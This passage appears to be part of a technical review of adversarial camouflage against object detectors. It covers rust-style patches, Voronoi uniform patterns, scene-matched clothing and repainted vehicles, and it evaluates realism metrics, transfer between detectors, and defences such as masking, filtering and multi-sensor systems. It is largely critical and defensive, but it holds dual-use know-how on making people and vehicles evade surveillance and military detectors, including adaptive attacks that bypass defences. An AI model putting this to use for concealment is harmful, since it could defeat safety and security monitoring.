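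SSIM also depends on the patch's size, because every unchanged window scores 1. A garish sticker that covers 5% of the image and scores 0 there gives the image an SSIM of 0.95, while convincing rust that covers 30% and scores 0.5 there gives it 0.85. In the size test of the *Rust-Style Patch*, SSIM fell as the patch grew, although the style was always rust.

Deng and colleagues calculate their patch's combined score by multiplying its success rate by SSIM and dividing by patch size, so a small patch benefits twice, once through SSIM and again through the division. Without the division, the rust patch scores 1.4 times as high as NaturalAE instead of 10 times as high.

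Applying the same formula to the size test gives a 70% lower score when the patch grows from 13.5% to 40% of the target, even though the attack becomes slightly more successful and SSIM falls by only 11%. Nearly all of the drop comes from dividing by size. A small patch can be an advantage, but the score doesn't measure whether people would mistake it for rust, and the published tables contain no human ratings.

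In the controllable-editing study, all three methods had almost the same SSIM, between 0.959 and 0.964, when the scene-level strategy was used on aerial photographs, yet participants clearly preferred the new method. Fang and colleagues used SSIM only to check that the vehicle kept its structure, a use that suits the formula better.

SSIM is also more informative when it compares the texture with the ordinary picture it should resemble. Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) did this in *AdvART* for patches that imitate a chosen artwork, and their best patch scored 0.95. The approach works because an artwork's lines have fixed positions. It would work badly for rust, since two equally realistic stains can have marks in different places and score close to zero.

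### Claims without human observers

Yan and colleagues want VFACamou's clothing to deceive people as well as detectors, but their evidence on appearance is a computed score for colour similarity between the texture and its surroundings. They report a score of 75.32% with the naturalness loss and 64.22% without it. The score combines the distance between colours with histogram intersection, which compares how much of each colour two images contain.

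To calculate histogram intersection, software sorts the pixels of the texture and the background into colour groups, then adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. If the background is 60% green, 30% brown and 10% grey, and the texture is 50% green, 20% brown and 30% grey, the result is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80%. The arrangement of the colours makes no difference, so a chequerboard in the right proportions would score 100%, although a person would notice it immediately among trees.

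The gain of 11 points shows that the naturalness loss brings the colours closer to the surroundings. Whether people then take longer to see the wearer is an open question. The paper reports detection rates only for software that looks for humans, although the phrase "reducing human detection rates" in its summary could easily be taken to mean a test with observers.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* ends by claiming that people cannot distinguish its optimised patterns from regular Voronoi patterns. The claim is plausible because both have the same palette and number of cells. However, the Fraunhofer researchers did not test it with observers, and the soft edges between some cells might make an optimised pattern recognisable at close range.

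A simple test would show people an optimised and a random pattern side by side and ask which is which. If they cannot tell, they should be right about half the time, or between 40 and 60 times in 100 independent attempts. That result would show that the optimised pattern looks as ordinary as other splinter camouflage, but not how well it hides its wearer. The Fraunhofer researchers say they do not claim physical stealth, and that questions of human perception require controlled studies with ethical approval.

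### Using a detector in place of an observer

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so camouflage researchers have looked for a replacement. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) compared human observers with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector. They inserted a person into photographs of a bushy, sandy landscape and of a city, varying the person's position and camouflage suit. A lower confidence score from the detector was supposed to indicate better camouflage.

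Six people then looked at 64 of these images, four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the person in the image, which gave the search time. Next, they looked at a point far from the person and moved their gaze closer until they could recognise the person out of the corner of their eye. Viewers have to look closer to a well-camouflaged person to recognise them, so the distance between the gaze and the person measures how conspicuous the person is.

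Overall, the detector's confidence agreed well with the human results. A similar conference paper from SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, used YOLO to choose camouflage colours for a soldier. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varied the most successful colours to find those that hid the soldier best. The best colours depended on whether the search considered one location or a whole scene, and the researchers validated their results with human observers.

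People and detectors responded differently at close range, where Van der Burg and colleagues found that the detector was particularly sensitive to high-contrast patterns that break up the shape of the body. One kind of suit had a single colour, the average of an area in one of the scenes. Another had a fractal pattern of blotches of many sizes, in colours from the same area. The detector's average confidence was 0.85 for the single colour and 0.55 for the fractal pattern.

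In the city, the detector became more confident as a person wearing one fractal suit moved further away, although distance normally makes people harder to detect. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the pattern did not follow the wearer's arms and legs, so the detector did not classify a large, nearby figure as a person. From further away, the fine pattern was no longer visible and the suit worked much like a plain one.

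This difference matters a great deal for adversarial textures because they are optimised to confuse the detector, whether or not they confuse people. Thys and colleagues' printed square, for example, hid its holder from YOLOv2 but attracted the attention of passers-by. A detector can be a reasonable stand-in for people when it assesses ordinary camouflage, but its failure to find an adversarial texture is almost no evidence of whether people would notice it. Using a second detector would help only partly, since a texture may fool both.

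The human experiment was also small. Two of the six participants had co-written the paper, and none had a military background. Every image contained a person in one of eight positions per background, and each position appeared 16 times, so participants could have learned where to look. That would have shortened their search times and reduced the differences between suits. The researchers used still images because movement gives away even a well-camouflaged object, so their results do not apply to somebody walking.

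Other camouflage researchers also doubt that software can replace observers entirely. In *Hiding in Plain Parameters*, a design project at Delft University of Technology, Duijnhouwer (2026) warns that automated evaluations "may not reflect human perception". The review *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (2025) calls for methods that deal with both human and AI detection.

Researchers could easily adapt the search task to adversarial textures. They could time how long people take to find somebody in photographs where the person wears VFACamou's clothing, ordinary woodland camouflage or an unoptimised texture from the same diffusion model. If people took equally long with both generated textures, the optimisation would not have made the wearer easier to find. Comparing the clothing with the woodland uniform would show whether it conceals its wearer as well as standard camouflage.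 None of the human studies of adversarial textures described above measured search times.

### What a natural appearance costs

Requiring a texture to look ordinary leaves an optimiser fewer textures to choose from, so the strongest one it can find may be weaker than before but cannot be stronger. In practice, the loss in strength varies widely. For example, Adhikari and colleagues' small aircraft patch lost most of the effect of optimisation when they made it less colourful.

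Guesmi and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They asked 20 people aged 19 to 59 who didn't know the topic to rate patches from 0 to 100% for naturalness and the absence of conspicuous patterns. They compared AdvART with NAP, a patch made by an image generator, and with the patches by Huang and colleagues and by Thys and colleagues. The table shows these ratings and the average precision (AP) of five detectors on photographs of people, in percent. AP without a patch is 100 by definition.

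| Patch | Naturalness | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvART | 94.45% | 20.8 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 17.7 | 8.8 |
| NAP | 47.75% | 12.1 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 22.6 | 8.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | 18.15% | 48.6 | 54.4 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Thys and colleagues | 15% | 2.1 | 22.5 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 3.3 |

The patch by Thys and colleagues, which had no constraint on its appearance, was stronger than AdvART by 5 to 26 points on four of the five detectors. On YOLOv3, AdvART was stronger by almost 7 points. A natural appearance usually weakened the attack, but sometimes only slightly. NAP's test was easier than AdvART's because its designers had optimised it without random changes in size, angle and light.

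A patch that looks odd is not necessarily strong. Huang and colleagues constrained their patterns to resemble natural images, yet raters found them hardly more natural than the garish square, and they were by far the weakest in this comparison. The patterns were originally designed to attack Faster R-CNN, which may explain their weak results against YOLO.

AdvART's high rating also depends on where the patch goes. Many T-shirts carry pictures, so an artwork on one is unremarkable. The same picture would seem odd on a uniform or a lorry, even if people rated it as natural on its own.

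Guesmi and colleagues observed that their patch became both more natural and more effective during optimisation. This is consistent with the trade-off, because a patch that starts out poor in both respects can improve in both. The two aims conflict only once every change that improves one harms the other.

The choice of naturalness loss affects how soon that happens. Guesmi and colleagues first compared the patch with the artwork by squared differences between pixels, which gave an AP of 14% and an SSIM of 0.88. They then used cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of pixel values and ignores their common scale. This made the patch both stronger, with an AP of 8.81%, and closer to the artwork, with an SSIM of 0.95.

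A better image generator could ease the trade-off in a similar way, because it offers more ordinary-looking pictures to choose from. Suppose one such picture in 10,000 hides the object. A generator that can make only 1,000 different pictures has about a 10% chance of including one that works, while one that can make 100,000 almost certainly includes several. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the compromise in patches like NAP to the limited range of older generators, and show that NAP's method can also produce unrealistic pictures.

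The controllable-editing results from 2026 support this idea to some extent. Participants preferred the diffusion-based method to AdvCam, and it also lowered AP50 much further. Fang and colleagues say that the versions in their second human study, including one without the style loss, were about equally effective against the detector. If so, matching the surroundings weakened the attack very little. However, they do not give separate detection figures for each version.

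Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the newer version 3.5 as the generator gave mixed results. The image-level attack on aerial photographs became stronger, lowering AP50 from 18.3 to 17.0 for Faster R-CNN and from 13.7 to 8.8 for ViTDet. SSIM also rose slightly, from 0.972 to 0.978. On street-level photographs, the scene-level attack became weaker while SSIM barely changed. People did not rate the newer generator's pictures, so it is unclear whether they looked more natural.

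## Transfer to other detectors, and defences

A texture that looks ordinary to people must also fool a detector that the attacker has probably never seen. An outsider can't tell which model processes a camera's pictures, and the operator can quickly replace the model while the paint or cloth stays the same. The attacker therefore optimises the texture against a substitute model, called a surrogate, and relies on it transferring to the real detector. The attacker usually gets no feedback either, because a person walking past a camera can't see whether the system detected them.

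Results on the surrogate show how strong an attack can become, but the practical risk is better judged from results on other detectors, provided they really differ from the surrogate. Many public detectors were trained on the same COCO photographs, and some share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture, so they may have the same weaknesses.

### Voronoi patterns on other versions of YOLO

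*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* optimised all its patterns against YOLOv10b, then tested the clothing patterns on several models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. AP fell by about 0.37 on average, compared with the unoptimised reference patterns. On YOLOv10b, the average drop was 0.36 with the original backgrounds and 0.44 with new ones, so the patterns lost little or none of their effect on the other models.

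The average drop for a single model ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. The version number is a poor guide to robustness, because YOLOv9s, a smaller model of the same generation as YOLOv9e, had a drop of 0.50. The palette mattered less, with average drops ranging from 0.33 for Sahara to 0.43 for Night 1.

Some of the smallest models seemed more robust than larger ones, but their AP with the reference patterns was about 0.20 lower than that of the largest models, so they had less to lose. For example, if AP falls from 0.50 to 0.20 in a small model and from 0.70 to 0.35 in a large one, the small model has the smaller drop but loses a larger share of its AP (60%, compared with 50%).

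This is a weak test of transfer because all the models belong to one family and were trained on COCO. The Fraunhofer researchers advise caution because they used only one surrogate. Their results don't show how the patterns would perform against Faster R-CNN or a detector built on a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

### VFACamou's results depend on the surrogate

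Yan and colleagues tested VFACamou, their scene-matched clothing, on a wider range of detectors. They optimised one texture against Faster R-CNN and another against YOLOv8, and did the same with older methods, of which UV-Attack was the strongest. The table gives the ASR on rendered people, in percent.

| Detector under test | VFACamou, from Faster R-CNN | UV-Attack, from Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, from YOLOv8 | UV-Attack, from YOLOv8 |
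|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0 | 43.3 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6 | 52.4 | 78.7 | 72.0 |
| FCOS | 95.6 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
| RetinaNet | 89.7 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| SSD | 78.4 | 48.7 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 66.1 | 37.0 | 66.9 | 58.4 |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3 | 5.1 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 11.9 | 24.6 | 35.9 |

With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, VFACamou beat UV-Attack on every detector. Its 95.6% success rate on Mask R-CNN is weak evidence of transfer, because Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added branch that outlines objects. The same rate on FCOS is stronger evidence, since FCOS predicts boxes without proposing regions first. On YOLOv3, however, the texture failed more than half the time.

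With YOLOv8 as the surrogate, UV-Attack was stronger than VFACamou on five of the eight detectors, and averaged 53.6% to VFACamou's 50.6% on the seven detectors other than YOLOv8. Yan and colleagues nevertheless write that VFACamou "consistently outperforms all baselines" in both white-box and transfer tests. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, VFACamou averaged 74.6% on the other seven detectors. The choice of surrogate thus mattered more than VFACamou's advantage over other methods.

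The texture optimised against Faster R-CNN came within a point of the white-box result on YOLOv8. Three of the older methods did better on YOLOv8 when their surrogate was Faster R-CNN than when it was YOLOv8 itself. The patch by Thys and colleagues, for example, hid the person from YOLOv8 in 47.8% of cases with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, but in only 28.4% with YOLOv8. White-box access should help an attacker, so the optimisation against YOLOv8 probably went badly in this study.

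SSD, an old detector, probably misses about a quarter of the rendered people whatever they wear. Those misses count as successes for every attack, so the SSD results need a correction, which the study doesn't provide. AdvCaT hid the person from SSD in 31.4% of cases but from Faster R-CNN in under 4%, and the other weak attacks also scored between 25% and 37% on SSD.

### Backbones and training data

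An older experiment helps separate the effects of backbone and detector design on transfer. Huang and colleagues put their patterns on eight areas of a virtual walking person and recorded how often various detectors still recognised a person. A pattern optimised on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone cut this rate to 4% on that detector. The rate stayed at 78% on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, but fell from 75% to 13% on SSD, a different detector design that also used VGG-16.

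This suggests that a shared backbone matters more than a shared detector design. In the reverse test, however, a pattern from the ResNet-101 version cut recognition to 10% on the VGG-16 version and 16% on SSD, so the VGG-16 models may simply have been easy to fool. Recognition by YOLOv3 stayed at about 70% with either pattern, and YOLOv3 also resisted transferred clothing patterns in the VFACamou tests.

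### Vehicles, transformers and language models

The vehicle attack in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* transferred between detectors with larger differences in design. Fang and colleagues optimised it against either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, whose backbone is a transformer, and tested the edited photographs on other models. They also tested whether language models that can process images could detect a vehicle in them. The table gives AP50 for the detectors and accuracy for the language models, both in percent and averaged over the image-level and scene-level strategies.

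| Model under test | LINZ, unaltered | LINZ, from Faster R-CNN | LINZ, from ViTDet | COCO, unaltered | COCO, from Faster R-CNN | COCO, from ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | – | 11.4 | 85.6 | – | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | 97.8 | 33.7 | – | 91.4 | 40.0 | – |
| YOLOv5 | 97.4 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 88.3 | 30.2 | 34.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 95.4 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| Language models | 96.3 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 31.8 | 33.0 |

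The attack remained strong on every model. On the aerial LINZ photographs, the camouflage made for ViTDet lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 11.4, while the camouflage made for Faster R-CNN itself lowered it only to 22.9.

As in the white-box tests, repainting alone causes some of this effect. On LINZ, restyling without an attack lowered ViTDet's average AP50 from 97.8 to 69.1, and the transferred attack lowered it by another 35 points. On COCO, restyling lowered it from 91.4 to 72.9, and the transferred attack lowered it further to 40.0. On both datasets, the attack caused more than half of the total drop even though it was optimised against a different detector, which is good evidence of transfer.

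No such comparison with restyled vehicles exists for the language models. Their accuracy on LINZ fell below chance, which means they usually answered that no vehicle was there. The crops were only 112 pixels wide before enlargement, so the vehicle may have become hard for anyone to recognise. The test still matters for systems that use a language model to check a detector's output against the picture, since the same paint could mislead both.

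Using a transformer does not in itself protect a detector from adversarial patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked 11 detectors with patches made for each one. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the lowest average AP50, 4.56%. These were white-box attacks, so they show how vulnerable the detector can be but not how well patches made for other detectors transfer to it.

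It would be useful to test the camouflage on open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words. The Voronoi, VFACamou and controllable-editing experiments did not include one. The most similar models tested were language models, which classified whether a vehicle was present but did not output bounding boxes.

### Training on attacked images

A defender can also change the detector. In adversarial training, the defender adds textures to the training pictures and teaches the detector to find the objects anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, $I$ for a training picture and $X$ for a set of possible textures, the aim is

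$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_{x \in X} L_{det}(\theta; I, x)\Big]$$

Here $L_{det}$ measures the detector's errors, including missed objects. The inner step searches for the texture in $X$ that causes the most errors, and the outer step adjusts the detector to reduce them. This training prepares the detector only for textures in or near $X$. If $X$ contains garish squares, the training won't necessarily help the detector handle rust textures.

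Military patterns are easier to include in a detector's training data because they use a fixed palette, so the defender can generate thousands of Voronoi patterns in known army colours. The Fraunhofer researchers suggest their patterns could inform such training, but they did not retrain a detector. Rust varies more in shape and position, so the defender would need more examples. Scene-matched textures are harder still, because the training data would have to include almost any surface found outdoors.

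If a detector sees splinter patterns only on people during training, it may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a person and wrongly detect people in tents and netting with the same pattern. The training set should therefore include these patterns on other objects.

Zheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to separate programs that look for patches. They built a set of 94,000 images with 94 patches, including some that resemble dogs or cartoons, and report that training on it improved existing defences by 15.09% in AP50. More variety helps, but *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that many defences remain vulnerable to patches or noise unlike those they were built for, and calls the resulting protection "shallow".

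### Finding and masking suspicious regions

Most patch defences leave the detector unchanged and remove the patch from the picture before detection. Zheng and colleagues compared nine such methods on people carrying patches. The table gives the average AP50 (in percent) over all attacks and detectors, and the lowest value for any combination.

| Defence | What it does | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
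| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | looks for regions unlike clean pictures, using a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | outlines patches | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | draws boxes around patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | smooths regions with strong local changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | draws boxes around patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | outlines patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | uses assumed properties of patches | 58.9 | 19.0 |
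| Zmask | uses assumed properties of patches | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | looks for regions unlike clean pictures, using a generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The best defences restored much of the lost accuracy. NutNet was both effective and fast, taking 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for live video. A defence can also reduce accuracy by removing useful parts of the picture. Under attack, YOLOv7 had an AP50 of 65.1 with no defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

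NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but NutNet gave the lowest attack success rate, even though its masks were only average. In 540 photographs of printed patches, the defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

Several of these methods work less well against natural-looking textures. LGS relies on a patch having stronger local changes than the rest of the picture, but a Voronoi pattern is mostly flat colour. If its cells were squares 16 pixels wide, only 31 of the 256 pixels in each (12%) would differ from the neighbour below or to the right, compared with nearly all the pixels in a random pattern. A defender could lower the threshold, but LGS would then also smooth brick walls, foliage and ordinary camouflage jackets.

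Zheng and colleagues conclude, however, that natural-looking patches are hard to catch mainly because of how their distribution compares with that of the data the defences are based on, rather than because of their fine detail. A rust stain could be a good example. A model that has learned what clean pictures contain should treat rust on steel as normal, but it might flag rust on glass or plastic.

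Masking an adversarial pattern can be less effective when the pattern covers the whole surface. If the software masks a printed square held in front of the body, the detector can still use the head, arms and legs, but masking a camouflage suit leaves only the face and hands, so the detector may still miss the person. Certified defences guarantee a result under strict assumptions, including limits on the size and number of patches. A repainted lorry would normally fall outside those limits.

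In an adaptive attack, the attacker includes the defence in the optimisation, so the texture has to survive the defence's masking as well as fool the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks can largely bypass existing defences. Defences with complex or random components resisted them relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share.

### When the camouflage gives the object away

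An adversarial patch can itself be a useful sign of a hidden object, since such patches rarely appear where there is nothing to hide. Van Etten (2022) made this argument about images taken from aircraft, drones and satellites in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, and proposed running a patch detector alongside the ordinary one and treating a hit from either as a detection.

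In his first test, he pasted ten existing patches from Thys and colleagues and from Adhikari and colleagues onto satellite images. A detector trained on these patches found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.69. F1 is high only if the detector finds most patches and raises few false alarms.

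Van Etten then optimised 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in the VisDrone collection of drone photographs. He made most of them partly transparent to try to make them harder to notice. On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.38. But a patch detector trained on ten of them found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68, higher than the vehicle detector's score on unpatched vehicles.

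Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were easier to detect. Only four of the 24 patches kept both the vehicle and patch detection scores below 0.55, the threshold for making the vehicle harder to find overall. The patch detector also worked on patches it had not been trained on, with an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the ten in its training set.

The patch detector mostly failed to find two black-and-white patches, with patch F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. These patches lowered the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38, respectively. Van Etten suspects that they differed too much from the coloured patches used for training. This can't be the whole explanation if the names of his patches are accurate, because two of the ten training patches also have "gray" in their names. The detector also found four other "gray" patches that it was not trained on, with scores between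 0.61 and 0.89. The two failures still show that a patch detector can find most designs but miss an unfamiliar one.

None of the patches imitated an ordinary surface, and his argument applies poorly to rust because rust has many innocent explanations, while a garish square on a car roof has almost none. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 vehicles on a road are rusty and one carries an adversarial stain. A detector that finds the adversarial stain but also flags a tenth of the real rust would produce 30 false alarms. Someone would then have to inspect all 31 vehicles for a stain designed to pass as ordinary rust.

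The argument is stronger for uniforms, as long as the defender is looking for soldiers. A detector for splinter patterns doesn't need to tell optimised patterns from ordinary ones, because both indicate a person in uniform. Armies also use few standard patterns, so training pictures are easier to collect. The method would be less useful in a town where civilians wear camouflage jackets, or at distances where the cells merge into one colour.

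Scene-matched textures are the hardest to flag. A program that flags everything resembling grass would flag the whole meadow, so it would have to look for vehicle-shaped areas of grass texture, which is close to the original detection task.

Making camouflage look ordinary can weaken the attack, though. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that practical, constrained textures fooled vehicle detectors less than unconstrained ones. Combining texture with changes to the vehicle's shape restored the attack to a similar strength. Defenders who force attackers to avoid garish patches may therefore weaken the attack even if they don't detect the disguised version.

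### Cleaning the picture

Instead of searching for a patch, a defender can filter the whole picture and hope to remove whatever misleads the detector. The filter has to keep real edges, or it will damage the objects as well. A bilateral filter does this by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours of a different colour. For a pixel $p$ with brightness $I(p)$, the weight of a neighbour $q$ is

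$$w(p,q) = e^{-\lVert p-q \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-(I(p)-I(q))^2 / 2\sigma_r^2}$$

The constant $\sigma_s$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\sigma_r$ controls how quickly it falls with difference in brightness. With $\sigma_r = 0.1$, a difference of 0.05 multiplies the weight by 0.88, so faint noise averages out. A difference of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.0003, so sharp borders between light and dark paint survive, and rust blotches and camouflage cells have many of these.

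Fang and colleagues tested a bilateral filter and non-local means denoising, which averages pixels with similar surroundings, on their camouflaged COCO vehicles. The table gives AP50 in percent.

| Detector and strategy | Unaltered vehicle | Camouflage, no filter | Denoising | Bilateral filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, image-level | 85.6 | 15.0 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, scene-level | 85.6 | 16.6 | 28.2 | 25.4 |
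| ViTDet, image-level | 91.4 | 19.2 | 36.4 | 25.5 |
| ViTDet, scene-level | 91.4 | 12.5 | 27.4 | 23.0 |

Denoising recovered between 17% and 24% of the lost AP50, and the bilateral filter between 9% and 13%. Neither filter could recover all of it, because neither can restore a restyled vehicle's original colour. A fairer target is the AP50 of vehicles restyled without an attack, which was between 65 and 74. By that measure, denoising recovered roughly a quarter to a third of the drop in AP50 caused by the adversarial loss.

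Fang and colleagues say the attack is resistant because it changes the vehicle's general appearance and does not rely on fragile fine detail. The optimisation did not include these filters, but an attacker who expected them could add them to its random conditions, as attackers already do with noise and blur.

In earlier work, Huang and colleagues tested their visible UPC patterns against four defences developed for classifiers: a denoising network, random resizing and padding, a set of image transformations, and pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones. They report that the detectors' precision stayed low with all four, and that some of the smoothing methods made the attack stronger. UPC's loss already encourages smooth patterns, so the defences probably had little fine noise to remove. The tests date from an early stage of the field, when most defences targeted faint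 changes to image files.

### More frames and more detectors

A detector has a chance to find a person in every frame of a video. If it missed the person in each frame independently with probability $m$, it would miss them in all $n$ frames with probability $m^n$. Zhou and colleagues' printed clothing hid the wearer in 86.2% of frames, so with independent misses the wearer would go undetected in 23% of ten-frame videos and almost no hundred-frame videos. The detector actually never found the wearer in 39.6% of the videos. Independent misses would produce that figure if the videos were about six frames long, but ordinary walking videos are far longer. Misses evidently cluster, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view.

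Frames taken from different directions are more useful than many frames from one direction. They help against a small rust patch, which is visible from only some sides, but help less against a texture that covers the whole surface. Huang and colleagues found that motion blur, distance and steep viewing angles weakened their patterns, so a moving target is likely to pass through some views in which it is easier to detect.

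A defender can also run two different detectors on each frame. Yan and colleagues' texture optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93.0% of cases, but from YOLOv3 in only 40.3%. The two detectors can't both miss the person more often than YOLOv3 alone does, so a system that accepts a detection from either would miss the person in at most 40.3% of cases. It would also raise more false alarms, because each detector adds its own. An attacker could respond by optimising against both, so the second detector protects best if it differs greatly from common public models.

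### Infrared and radar

Thermal cameras and radar measure properties that printed colour barely affects. A lorry with a warm engine can stand out in a thermal image however its doors look, and a thin layer of brown ink makes almost no difference to the radio waves the lorry reflects. This applies equally to small rust stains and full-surface patterns. The Voronoi, VFACamou and controllable-editing tests used only ordinary colour images, so they don't show how the camouflage would perform against a system with a second kind of sensor.

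Infrared detectors also have weaknesses. The QR-like clothing in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, for example, used insulating material to change the wearer's heat pattern. An attacker could in principle wear such material under a printed uniform, but would have to make the two layers work together as the body warms them. Thermal cameras also pick up less contrast around dawn and dusk, when an object and its surroundings may be equally warm.

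The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a texture hides a person from the colour camera in 90% of cases, and the infrared detector misses 20% of people, independently of the texture. If the system raises an alarm when either sensor detects someone, it misses 18% of people. If it requires both to detect someone, to avoid false alarms, it misses 92%, slightly more than the camera alone.
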